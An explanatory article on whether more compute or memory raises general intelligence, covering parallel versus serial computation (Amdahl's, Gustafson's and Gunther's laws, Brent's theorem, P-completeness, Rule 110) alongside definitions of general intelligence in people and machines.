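# Whether extra compute or memory scales general intelligence: the limits of parallel and serial computation

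## More compute, more memory and what they might scale

Compute is a machine's capacity to carry out operations such as additions and comparisons. Memory is its capacity to store and retrieve information. An owner can add to either by buying more processors or storage chips, and buildings to house them. Computer scientists and psychologists have both studied whether a mind or a machine becomes more intelligent as it gains compute and memory, or only works faster and does more. The growth of artificial intelligence (AI) has increased the amount of money that depends on the answer. Much of the recent progress in AI came from parallel hardware, as Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. Engineers moved from central processors, which do a few things at a time, to graphics processors, which do thousands, and they designed neural networks to suit the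 new chips.

The benefit of extra compute depends on what kind it is. A processor that runs twice as fast halves the time of every step in a calculation. Adding a second processor at the original speed helps only if it can do useful work at the same time as the first.

### Work, depth and width

A person adding eight numbers with a pencil adds the second to the first, the third to that total, and so on, making seven additions. The *work* of a computation is its total number of elementary operations, on however many processors, so here the work is seven. The *serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Here it is also seven, because each addition after the first needs the previous total.

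Four people can instead add the numbers in pairs at the same time, which gives four subtotals. Two of them then add the subtotals in pairs, and one adds the last two figures. This still takes seven additions, but the serial depth falls to three. The *width*, the number of operations that can happen at the same time, falls from four in the first round to one in the last.

*Latency*, the time until one task is finished, has dropped from seven steps to three. The *speedup* is the time one person needs divided by the time several need. Here it is 7/3, or about 2.3, with four times as many people, and a fifth person would have no work to do.

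If the same four people get four lists instead of one, each person can add up one list alone, and all four totals are ready after seven steps. No list is finished sooner than one person could finish it, but the group finishes four times as many lists in the same time. This is a gain in *throughput*, the number of tasks finished per unit of time. A data centre that answers a million users at once uses its compute mostly for throughput.

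The group in the example also needs more memory than the person adding alone. That person has to keep only a running total and look at one new number at a time, while the group needs all eight numbers available at once and somewhere to write four subtotals. More memory permits procedures that need more information at hand, and it lets a machine look up an old result instead of recomputing it, but it does not make any single addition faster.

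Serial depth is primarily a property of a procedure, since rearranging the same additions cut it from seven to three. Computer scientists call a problem *inherently serial* when it can be solved in reasonable time but they believe no rearrangement would let a reasonable number of processors solve it drastically faster.

### Easy and hard Sudoku

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with Sudoku, in which each digit from 1 to 9 must appear once in every row, column and small square of a grid. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many of the blanks independently, using what the grid already shows. In a hard one, the solver has to fill one blank before the next becomes clear. Many easy puzzles and one hard puzzle may take the same total computation, but more processors speed up only the easy ones.

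Suppose fifty easy puzzles take a minute each and one hard puzzle takes fifty minutes. One solver needs fifty minutes for either job. Fifty solvers can finish the easy puzzles in a minute, but the hard puzzle still takes fifty minutes because only one of them can work on it.

The example is simplified, and extra solvers can help a little with real hard puzzles. The idle solvers could each guess a different digit for some blank and see whose guess leads to a contradiction, which would save some time. Liu and colleagues also limit their formal claims to the general case of a problem, so a parallel method may still solve most of the instances that come up in practice, or give an approximate answer that is good enough. Still, the example shows that a single figure for total compute leaves out something important. Liu and colleagues complain that researchers who study how AI improves with scale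 commonly report computation this way, and so treat width and depth as interchangeable.

### General intelligence in people

*Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (2021), a review of research on the biology of intelligence, quotes a much-cited definition of intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly, among other things. Psychologists measure it with batteries of cognitive tests. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, even though the tests differ widely in content. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and proposed a single underlying variable, *g*, to explain it.

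The pattern is among the best-established findings in psychology. According to *Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci* (2018), hundreds of studies have found that one general factor, *g*, accounts for around 40% of the variation in people's scores across a diverse set of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40–60%. In the usual scheme, broad abilities come below *g*. One of these is fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on learned knowledge.

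Researchers disagree about what *g* is. Krakauer separates the statistical regularity, which hardly anyone denies, from the claim that a single capacity in the brain causes it. Arthur Jensen, a psychologist who held the causal view, identified that capacity with processing speed or neural efficiency. Others think the tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many separate processes, or because abilities reinforce one another as a child develops. On these accounts, *g* is an index, like an average, and causes nothing. If Jensen was right, better hardware might raise one quantity and every ability with it, but if *g* is only an index, there may be no such quantity to raise.

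An IQ score measures a person relative to other people. Test designers set the average at 100 and choose the spread by convention, so an IQ of 140 does not represent twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 70. A claim that doubling some resource would double a person's intelligence therefore has no clear meaning on this scale.

### General intelligence in machines

There is less agreement about machines. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system with abilities as broad as a person's. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model's results with many tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, and noted that the field accepts none of them as the standard.

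Two of the more careful proposals draw on human psychology but disagree about whether to count speed. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities at 10% each, including speed and working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold and manipulate at one time. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also lists ten faculties, and for each it proposes reporting the percentage of a sample of adults that a system outperforms. It leaves out speed, which depends partly on hardware and network connections, but recommends that testers record it separately. A faster chip could therefore by itself raise a machine's general intelligence score under the first proposal without changing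 its profile under the second.

ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests for AI, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its test ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into small unfamiliar games without instructions and counts the actions it needs, so speed alone doesn't improve the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the same model under two memory arrangements. When the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, it scored 62.7%. When the software around it also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, the score at the same setting rose to 98.6%, and the cost fell from about $26,000 to about $17,000.

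Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its tools, but admit that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. By November 2026, the best models had little or no room to improve on the test. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI when it published that model's results.

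One can also ask whether machines have a *g* of their own. Krakauer treated AI models as if they were people sitting a battery of tests, and found that a single factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, far more than in humans. This comparison overstates the evidence for a machine *g*, because developers build each model to improve on the one before. Later models therefore do better than early ones on every test, which is enough to make scores rise together. After models trained to reason at length arrived, the factor's share on a smaller set of four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64%, though the 64% figure rests on only four models. Others still combine many test results into one number. On the Capabilities Index of the research organisation Epoch AI, GPT-5 stood at 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 at about 162 in June 2026. Such an index ranks models well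 enough, but it doesn't show whether the newer model solves harder problems or makes fewer mistakes on the old ones.

### Three things the claim can mean

The claim that more hardware gives more intelligence might mean that a system solves the same problems sooner (lower latency), solves more problems at once (higher throughput), or solves problems it could not solve before. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide written for an online reading group, illustrates the three meanings with a better baker, who may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. When people speak of intelligence, they usually mean the ability to solve harder problems.

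These distinctions become less clear when there is a deadline. A problem that would take a person a thousand years of thought is, in practice, beyond that person, but a mind that ran a thousand times faster would solve it in a year. If the old system would have solved the problem given unlimited time, the new hardware only made it faster. Extra memory can do more than that, because a machine with a fixed amount of memory can pass through only a limited number of states before it repeats itself, so there are some problems it can't solve however long it runs.

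The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew similar distinctions in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on minds that far exceed the human level. A *speed superintelligence* can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*). A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent, as humans are compared with other animals.

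Speed superintelligence closely matches the first reading of the claim, and quality superintelligence matches the idea of solving harder problems. Collective superintelligence fits less well with solving more problems at once, because Bostrom had in mind more than volume. A firm or a scientific field can divide one large problem among its members and finish it sooner, or combine what they know to solve something none of them could have solved alone. This works only if the problem can be divided, and the members must spend effort communicating. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

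Bostrom thought the differences between the forms of superintelligence would matter less in the long run, since any one of them could develop the technology to create the others. Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College, called this an odd conclusion, using sped-up intelligence as his example. His doubt is reasonable, because a very fast mind of ordinary quality gets more attempts at designing a better one, but more attempts might not be enough to find the design.

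### The main positions

Gwern, a writer on AI and statistics, holds that intelligence depends mostly on compute. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), he regards intelligence as "sufficient compute applied to search over programs" for one that predicts or optimises well. He grants that this leaves some questions open, such as why people seem to learn from so much less data than machines.

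Liu and colleagues argue that the kind of compute matters as much as the amount. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many problems in reasoning, decision-making and physical prediction requires longer chains of dependent steps, which extra parallel compute alone will not provide. They therefore want faster processors as well as more of them.

A third group argues that how a mind is organised matters more than how much hardware it has. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), observes that adding memory chips to a computer simulation of a brain would not enlarge the simulated person's working memory, which may depend more on how well the brain separates relevant information from irrelevant. He cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that brain size responds quickly to natural selection, so if a bigger brain had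 been enough, the evolutionary path from chimpanzees to humans would probably have been much shorter.

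## How much faster parallel processors make a fixed task

Most tasks contain some work that many processors can share and some that only one can do. Suppose a program takes an hour on one processor, and let p be the fraction of that hour that goes to shareable work. If extra processors make the shareable part s times faster, it takes p/s of an hour. The rest still takes 1 − p, while the other processors wait. The speedup S is therefore:

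S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a task that can't be shared among processors limits the speedup from adding more. If a task takes one processor an hour and 100 processors divide 95% of the work evenly, the new time is 0.05 + 0.95/100 = 0.0595 hours, or about three and a half minutes, which is a speedup of about 17. The remaining 5% takes three minutes however many processors are added, so the speedup can never pass 20. Twenty processors already give a speedup of about 10, while going from 100 to 1,000 saves only another half minute.

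Gene Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, made the argument without equations. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed in production runs were for "housekeeping", or organising data, and that share had barely changed in ten years. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve the share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Because housekeeping appeared to be sequential, it would limit the speedup from parallel processors to five to seven times. He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed rises by nearly as much. His percentages describe 1960s machines, and many later programs have a far smaller serial share, but the formula holds for any share.

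### Bigger tasks in the same time

John Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups at Sandia National Laboratories that seemed to exceed Amdahl's limit. Three physical simulations ran 1,016 to 1,021 times faster on 1,024 processors than on one. He put their serial share at 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200.

Gustafson's explanation was that people rarely buy a bigger machine to run the same problem. They choose a finer grid or add detail, and let the program run as long as before. Suppose the serial part takes a fraction f of the time on a machine with N processors. One processor would take f + (1 − f)N times as long to do the same enlarged job. This ratio is the "scaled speedup". If f is 5% and N is 100, the scaled speedup is about 95.

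Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law agree, although press articles at the time suggested that the Sandia team had disproved Amdahl's law, according to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a NASA technical report. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that the serial percentage is a share of the time on one processor in Amdahl's law, but a share of the time on many processors in Gustafson's. In the example, one processor would spend 95.05 units of time on the enlarged job, of which the serial part is 0.05 units, or about 0.05%. With that share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of about 95.

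Gustafson's approach therefore increases the problem size and the throughput, since the machine does 95 times as much work in the same time. It does not reduce the latency of the original task, which Amdahl's law still limits. The single-processor run in his comparison was also hypothetical.

A larger task can also have more serial steps. Halving the grid spacing in a three-dimensional simulation gives eight times as many points. As Amdahl described, the appropriate time step in such simulations shrinks in proportion to the spacing, so the program also needs twice as many time steps, and each must wait for the one before. Even with eight times as many processors, the run then takes twice as long.

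### When more processors slow the task down

Neither formula includes a cost for coordination. Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, added one. Holtman and Gunther (2008), in *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability*, give his law for the speedup from N processors as

N/(1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

Here a measures contention, the time processors spend waiting for something only one can use at a time, such as a locked table in a database. b measures the time they spend keeping their data consistent. If several processors hold copies of the same data and one changes its copy, the others need the update, so each of N processors may have to exchange updates with the N − 1 others. When b is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, with a as the serial fraction.

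The effect is easier to see in the time the task takes, as a share of the time on one processor:

(1 − a)/N + a + b(N − 1)

As N grows, the first term shrinks, the second stays the same and the third rises. The total is smallest when N is the square root of (1 − a)/b, and adding processors beyond that makes the task slower. For a = 0.05 and b = 0.001, the best N is about 31, where the speedup is 9.

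| Processors | Gustafson's scaled speedup, 5% of the parallel run serial | Amdahl's law, 95% shareable | Gunther's law, a = 0.05, b = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 29.5 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 95.1 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 950.1 | 19.6 | 0.95 |

With 1,000 processors, the last column has the task taking longer than it would on one.

Holtman and Gunther fitted the law to measurements of WebSphere, a program that runs business applications on servers, as the number of simulated users rose. They found a of about 0.18 and b of about 0.0005, which puts peak throughput near 42 users. They call falling throughput the norm, but their evidence is this one benchmark and a set of simulations they built to reproduce the formula. Gustafson's programs lost almost nothing at 1,024 processors. The loss depends heavily on what the processors share. Holtman and Gunther class parallel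 text search as nearly ideal, and online reservation systems, where everyone updates the same records, as among the worst cases. They also compare the law to Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Researchers have since tested Amdahl's law on teams of language models.

### Work, depth and the number of processors

Amdahl's law divides a task into a part with no parallelism and a part with as much as anyone likes. Real calculations fall in between, with a width that changes from step to step. In 1974 the mathematician Richard Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved a result that covers them. If a computation has work W and serial depth D, then N processors can finish it in a time of at most

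D + (W − D)/N

The proof adds up the time each step takes. With unlimited processors, the computation takes D steps. With only N processors, a step containing w operations takes w/N rounds, rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up adds at most (N − 1)/N of a round per step. Over D steps, the total is therefore at most W/N + D(N − 1)/N, which equals the formula above. The time also can't be less than D or W/N, so the true figure lies in a fairly narrow range.

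Adding a million numbers in pairs takes 999,999 additions at a depth of 20. A thousand processors need at most 1,020 steps, which is close to a thousandfold speedup. With 50,000 processors, the task takes at most 40 steps. The depth accounts for 20 of these, so adding more processors can save at most the other 20.

Brent used this result to show how far one can shorten a calculation that looks serial. Consider a nested expression such as a + b(c + d(e + …)) with a thousand different numbers. Evaluating it from the inside out takes 999 operations, each of which depends on the one before. Brent proved that algebraic rearrangement lets N processors evaluate any expression of n numbers in at most 4 log₂ n + 10(n − 1)/N steps, which is about 50 steps for a thousand numbers and a thousand processors. The rearranged expression can require up to ten times as many operations, so a single processor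 could take ten times as long to evaluate it as the original.

### One fast processor or many slow ones

A single processor that performs 100 operations per microsecond has the same total capacity as 100 processors that perform one each. The fast processor can imitate the slow ones by doing one operation for each in turn, completing the round within the same microsecond. It therefore finishes any program at least as soon as they do. Igor Markov's *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) uses the same argument to show that N equal processors can finish a task at most N times faster than one of them running its best program. If they were any faster, that one processor could beat its own best program by imitating them.

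A group of 100 processors cannot always match a single processor that is 100 times as fast as each of them. Both can add a million numbers in about a hundredth of a second. On a chain of a million dependent steps, the fast processor still takes a hundredth of a second, but the group takes a full second because 99 of its processors are idle. The theory of P-complete problems addresses the harder question of which problems require such a chain whatever method is used.

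Selim Akl (2018), in *Unconventional Wisdom*, disputes this asymmetry by describing computations that a parallel machine can complete and a sequential one cannot. All the examples of more-than-proportional gains in *Superlinear Performance* involve input that arrives in real time. A machine that can't take in data as fast as it arrives may lose some of it or answer too late. Parallel hardware therefore has an advantage in monitoring and control, but not on a problem whose data are already in memory.

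By this reasoning, a buyer should prefer one fast processor to several slower ones at the same price. In the 1960s, a single processor also gave more performance for the money. Amdahl cited figures showing that a computer's performance rose with the square of its cost, so doubling the hardware in one machine should quadruple its performance. He estimated that two processors with a shared memory needed 2.2 times the hardware of one and gave 1.8 times the performance.

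### Clock speeds

Markov recounts that Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling, and that other manufacturers kept their clocks between 1 and 6 gigahertz and put several processors on each chip instead. The industry had once forecast that 10 gigahertz was within reach. The power a circuit uses rises with its clock frequency and with the square of its voltage, so several slow processors at low voltage can do the same work as a fast one using less energy, provided that dividing the work adds little overhead.

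The fastest supercomputer of 2026, LineShine in Shenzhen, uses many slow cores (individual processors). It has 13.8 million of them running at only 1.55 gigahertz, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), which announced the June edition of the standard ranking. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that it was still first in November. Of the ten machines in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), a table of results on data-intensive calculations, LineShine has the highest score but the slowest listed clock. The fastest listed clock is 3.1 gigahertz.

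### The cost of moving data

Brent's proof leaves out the time needed to fetch data and pass it between processors. In an article that the University of Maryland summarises, William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, argues that such models suited the early days of computing, when communication and arithmetic required roughly equal resources. Since then, the capacity for arithmetic has grown much faster than the capacity to move data. The Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer, could do two arithmetic operations and three data movements at the same time. Recent machines can do 100 or even 200 operations for each movement, according to a talk that The Next Platform (2022) reported.

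The supercomputer LineShine has a theoretical peak of 2.736 exaflops, or 2.736 billion billion operations a second. TOP500 reports that it reaches 80% of that peak on a benchmark that solves a large, dense set of equations. On the data-intensive benchmark it manages 0.022 exaflops, less than 1% of its peak. Japan's older Fugaku has a fifth of LineShine's score on dense equations but nearly three-quarters of its score on the data-intensive test, so a count of operations per second is a poor guide to how fast a machine will finish a data-intensive task.

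Part of the difficulty is that signals take time and energy to travel. Markov notes that a clock cycle is now too short for a signal to cross a whole chip, and that chips spend more energy on communication than on computation. Even light takes about 155 cycles of LineShine's clock to cross a machine room 30 metres wide.

Distance also sets a limit that no engineering can remove. In t steps a signal can travel only a distance proportional to t, so only processors within that distance can contribute to the result. In three dimensions their number grows as t³, and each can do at most t operations, so the total grows at most as t⁴. The mathematician David Fisher proved in 1988 that a task with W operations therefore needs a time that grows at least as the fourth root of W, or as the cube root on a flat chip. This bound is loose and would still permit a speedup of around a billion for a trillion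 operations. But it rules out the very short times of abstract theory, such as adding n numbers in log₂ n steps for any n. Prada and Mali (2025), in *Realizable Circuit Complexity*, derive a tighter limit for tasks that need all n bits of their input present at once. Information has to enter through the machine's surface, so in three dimensions the time grows at least as the square root of n.

### Whether serial machines pay as much

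A single processor also has to fetch data, and from further away than processors that divide the memory among themselves. On a flat chip, a memory with 100 times the capacity is ten times as wide. If each of 100 processors keeps its own hundredth of the memory close by, each fetch travels about a tenth as far. If fetching takes up nearly all the time and no processor needs another's data, the group could finish up to 1,000 times as fast as one processor with the whole memory.

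Bilardi and Preparata (1995), in *Processor-Time Tradeoffs under Bounded-Speed Message Propagation*, showed that idealised machines whose signals travel at finite speed can achieve speedups greater than the number of processors, even over a well-written serial program. Markov allows that a group of processors can slightly exceed a proportional speedup because it has more cache, the small fast memory beside each processor, but replies that one could buy a single processor with a larger cache. That works on a small scale, but a larger cache takes up more room and so becomes slower, so Bilardi and Preparata are right in principle. In practice, the gap is often smaller than in the example, because one processor can copy a block of data into its cache and use it many times before fetching the next.

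The objection weakens one half of the asymmetry, since a serial machine may have to be more than N times as fast to imitate N processors that each have their own memory. But extra processors still don't speed up a chain of dependent steps. Suppose a program reads a series of records in a large memory, where each record gives the location of the next. Faster memory would shorten every step, but a thousand extra processors would all have to wait for the same record.

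## Problems that parallel hardware may not shorten

If those thousand processors all follow the chain of records from its start, they finish no sooner than one processor would. A different method can shorten the chain if there is a processor for every record in the memory. In the first round, each processor goes to the record that its own record points to and copies the location stored there into its own record. Every record then points two places along the chain. After the next round it points four places along, then eight. Crossing a million records this way takes 20 rounds and about 20 million lookups, whereas following the chain from its start takes one million lookups, one after another.

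A chain of dependent steps is weak evidence that a problem is inherently serial, because another method may skip those steps. Complexity theorists, who study how much time, memory and hardware problems require, have identified a large group of problems for which nobody has found such a method, but they have not proved that none exists.

### P and NC

The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Theorists use P as a rough stand-in for "solvable in reasonable time". If a method takes n³ steps, doubling the input multiplies the time by eight, whereas if it takes 2ⁿ steps, adding one item doubles the time.

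NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, which means in at most some fixed power of log n steps, where n is the input size. Logarithms grow slowly, so log₂ n is about 20 for a million items and 30 for a billion. Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can simulate polynomially many in polynomial time. Inherently serial problems are those in P but not in NC.

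Adding n numbers is in NC, since adding them in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. No method that combines two values at a time can do better. A result can depend on at most two of the original numbers after one round, four after two rounds, and 2ᵈ after d rounds. The total depends on all n, so d must be at least log₂ n.

Parallel processors can add two long numbers in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of digits, although addition looks serial because a carry may have to pass through every column, as in 999,999 + 1. Each column either produces a carry, blocks one, or passes on whatever arrives. Two neighbouring columns taken together also do one of these three things, so processors can combine the columns in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, to work out all the carries.

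It can take decades to discover that a problem is in NC. Bipartite matching asks whether everyone in two equal groups can pair off with a willing partner from the other group. Researchers knew in the 1980s that parallel processors could solve it quickly if they made random choices and accepted a small chance of failure. Five researchers found a way to do without the random choices only in June 2026, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*

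### Evaluating a circuit

A logic gate takes one or two bits and produces another. An AND gate gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and a NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. The circuit value problem is to find the bit that comes out of a network of gates, given a description of the network and the bits that go into it. One processor can solve it easily by evaluating each gate after the gates that feed it.

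Many processors can evaluate a circuit in rounds, each time computing every gate whose inputs are ready. The number of rounds equals the circuit's depth. A circuit of a million gates may be only 20 gates deep or hundreds of thousands deep.

Processors could start on the second half of a deep circuit before the first half has finished, but they would have to prepare for every combination of bits that might pass between the halves. When adding two numbers in binary, only one carry bit passes from each column to the next, so there are two possibilities. If ten wires connect the halves, there are 1,024, and if a hundred do, there are about 10³⁰, which is too many to prepare for. There may be a better shortcut, but nobody has found one that works for circuits in general.

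### P-completeness

A fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would give a fast parallel method for every problem in P. Suppose a program runs for T steps and uses M bits of memory. A circuit with T layers can produce the same answer, with each layer computing the contents of memory after one step from the contents after the previous step. The circuit has roughly T × M gates, which is a polynomial number if the program runs in polynomial time. The layers are copies of one another, so many processors can write them all out at once.

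If parallel processors could evaluate any circuit in polylogarithmic time, they could run any polynomial-time program quickly by writing out its circuit and then evaluating it. Evaluation would be fast even though the circuit is larger than the input, because the logarithm of its size grows slowly. For an input of length n and a circuit of n³ gates, that logarithm is only three times log n.

A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P has a fast parallel translation into it. Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that the circuit value problem is P-complete. Any other problem in P is also P-complete if the circuit value problem has a fast parallel translation into it. If any P-complete problem is in NC, then all of P is in NC, and the two classes are the same.

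Linear programming is a P-complete problem with many practical uses. A linear program asks for the best value of some total, such as a factory's profit, when all the limits are weighted sums, such as the hours of labour that each product needs. Dobkin, Lipton and Reiss (1979), in *Linear Programming Is Log-Space Hard for P*, proved that every problem in P translates into this form. The translation from circuits is short. For an AND gate with inputs x and y and output z, write the conditions

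z ≤ x, z ≤ y, z ≥ x + y − 1, z ≥ 0

If x and y are each 0 or 1, these conditions force z to equal the gate's correct output. The condition for a NOT gate is z = 1 − x. The circuit's output is the largest value that all the conditions together allow for the last gate. A fast parallel method for solving linear programs exactly would therefore also evaluate circuits quickly.

### Rule 110

Predicting even a very simple cellular automaton can be P-complete. In Rule 110, each cell in a row holds 0 or 1, and all cells update together at every step. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both of its neighbours are 1. All other cells stay the same. The P-complete problem is to find the value of a given cell after N steps.

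Liu and colleagues argue that predicting a later row of the cellular automaton Rule 110 requires going through every step, because Rule 110 is Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computer program given a suitable starting row. The argument also depends on how quickly Rule 110 runs those programs, because if it took exponentially many steps, the translation would be too long to be useful. Neary and Woods (2006) showed in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* that the slowdown is only polynomial.

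An automaton's definition does not by itself show whether steps can be skipped. Rule 90 sets each cell to 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1, and otherwise to 0. Over two steps, the cell's own earlier value cancels out, so the cell becomes 1 if exactly one of the two cells two places away was 1 at the start. The same rule applies to the cells four places away after four steps, eight places away after eight steps, and so on for every power of two. Processors can therefore reach step 1,000 in six jumps, of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 steps. Nobody knows of a comparable shortcut for Rule 110.

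### Whether NC and P differ

Nobody has proved that NC and P are different, and Liu and colleagues say that they assume they are. The main evidence for a difference is that researchers have found a long list of P-complete problems in many fields but no fast parallel method for any of them. A fast parallel method for just one would show that the two classes are equal.

AI systems proved so many results in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026 that any statement about which problems are open needs a date. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI released in October, but no separation of NC from P. One of them shows that making random choices does not let programs with very little memory solve more problems, but theorists already knew that all the problems these programs can solve are in NC.

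Whether circuit evaluation needs deep circuits was still an open question in late November, judging by *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. *VP ≠ VNP* treats as unproved the statement that circuits of polynomial size and a depth of about (log n)² cannot solve certain counting problems. These problems are at least as hard as anything in P, including circuit evaluation, so a proof that it needs deep circuits would also have proved that statement.

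Widely held beliefs about hardness can also turn out to be false. Many theorists had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a standard search problem, until OpenAI refuted it in October. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says the refutation lowered his confidence that P differs from NP, from 97% to 95%. (NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, though perhaps hard to find.) Whether P differs from NP is a separate question from whether NC differs from P, and a proof of one is not known to settle the other. But proving either separation requires showing that no method of a very general kind can work. Fortnow expects never to see a proof that P differs from NP, "by man or machine", according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

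### The number of operations and their depth

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, which Fortnow called the year's most important result in complexity theory so far. The result concerns the total number of operations a computation needs, not how many must run one after another, so it is not evidence against parallel hardware.

The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum of products, one for each way of choosing an entry from every row so that no two share a column. The determinant is the same sum with some of the plus signs changed to minus. VP is the class of polynomials that have polynomial degree and that a computer can evaluate with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. A polynomial's degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term, counting repeats. The determinant is in VP. Anthropic's proof shows that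 the permanent of an n × n table needs at least about 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3) operations, which eventually exceeds every polynomial.

Computing the permanent takes too much work, but its depth is modest, meaning it doesn't require a long chain of steps. The permanent of a 20 × 20 table is the sum of about 2.4 billion billion products. With enough processors, one could compute all the products at the same time in five rounds of multiplication, then add them in pairs in another 62 rounds.

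Depth is not a serious obstacle in VP, because any computation in VP can be rewritten to have depth at most proportional to (log n)² while still using only polynomially many operations. Valiant, Skyum, Berkowitz and Rackoff proved this in *Fast Parallel Computation of Polynomials Using Few Processors* (1983). Brent had shown something similar for single expressions, but this result also covers computations that reuse an intermediate result any number of times. The proof rewrites a polynomial as a sum of products of simpler polynomials, each with at most about half the degree, and then repeats the step on each of those. The number of halvings is proportional to log n, and adding up the terms after each halving takes a number of rounds that is also proportional to log n.

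Gaussian elimination, the usual way to compute a determinant, looks serial because it clears the matrix one column at a time, and each stage uses the numbers left by the previous one. A matrix with 1,000 rows takes 999 stages. With enough processors, other methods can compute the determinant in a number of steps proportional to (log₂ n)², where n is the number of rows. For 1,000 rows, (log₂ n)² is about 100, though the actual number of steps is this multiplied by a constant.

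The theorem does not put all of P in NC, because it requires the degree to be polynomial. Squaring a number n times in a row gives a polynomial of degree 2ⁿ. One multiplication can at most double the degree, so any arrangement of additions and multiplications needs a depth of at least n to produce that polynomial. This serial limit is proven, but it does not carry over to circuits of logic gates, where multiplying a bit by itself gives the same bit and so does not raise the degree.

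The 1983 theorem also weakens one of Liu and colleagues' examples of an inherently serial task. They compare solving school mathematics problems to evaluating a circuit of arithmetic operations, which is P-complete in general. A typical word problem adds up quantities and multiplies a few of them by prices or rates, so its degree is low and parallel processors could shorten the calculation even when the problem is long. Working out which operations the problem needs is a separate task, and the comparison doesn't show how serial that task is.

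### What unlimited hardware would do

Everything so far assumes a polynomial number of processors. With exponentially many, the method for crossing a chain of records works on any program. A program with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ states. Each state gets its own processor, which first records the state that follows it. In each round, every processor looks up the record held by the state it has noted and copies it, so its own record moves to the state two steps ahead, then four, then eight. A run of a million steps therefore takes 20 rounds.

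A program with m bits of memory that eventually stops can't run for more than 2ᵐ steps, because it would repeat a state and then loop forever. So m rounds are always enough. If m is polynomial in the size of the input, the parallel machine finishes in polynomial time, even where one processor would need exponential time. This covers every problem in NP, because one processor can try every possible solution in the same small memory, erasing each before it tries the next.

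Even a tiny program with 300 bits of memory, enough for less than 40 characters of text, would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ processors, one for each possible state. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The calculation also counts each lookup as one step, however far away the record is. A signal can reach only about t³ processors in t steps, so it would need around 10³⁰ steps to cross a machine of that size.

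Smaller amounts of extra hardware reduce depth by less. The value of a Rule 110 cell ten steps from now depends on 21 cells. A table of all their combinations has about two million entries and lets a machine advance ten steps with one lookup, which cuts 1,000 rounds to 100. A table for advancing 20 steps at a time needs 2.2 trillion entries, and the number of entries needed to cover all 1,000 steps at once has 603 digits.

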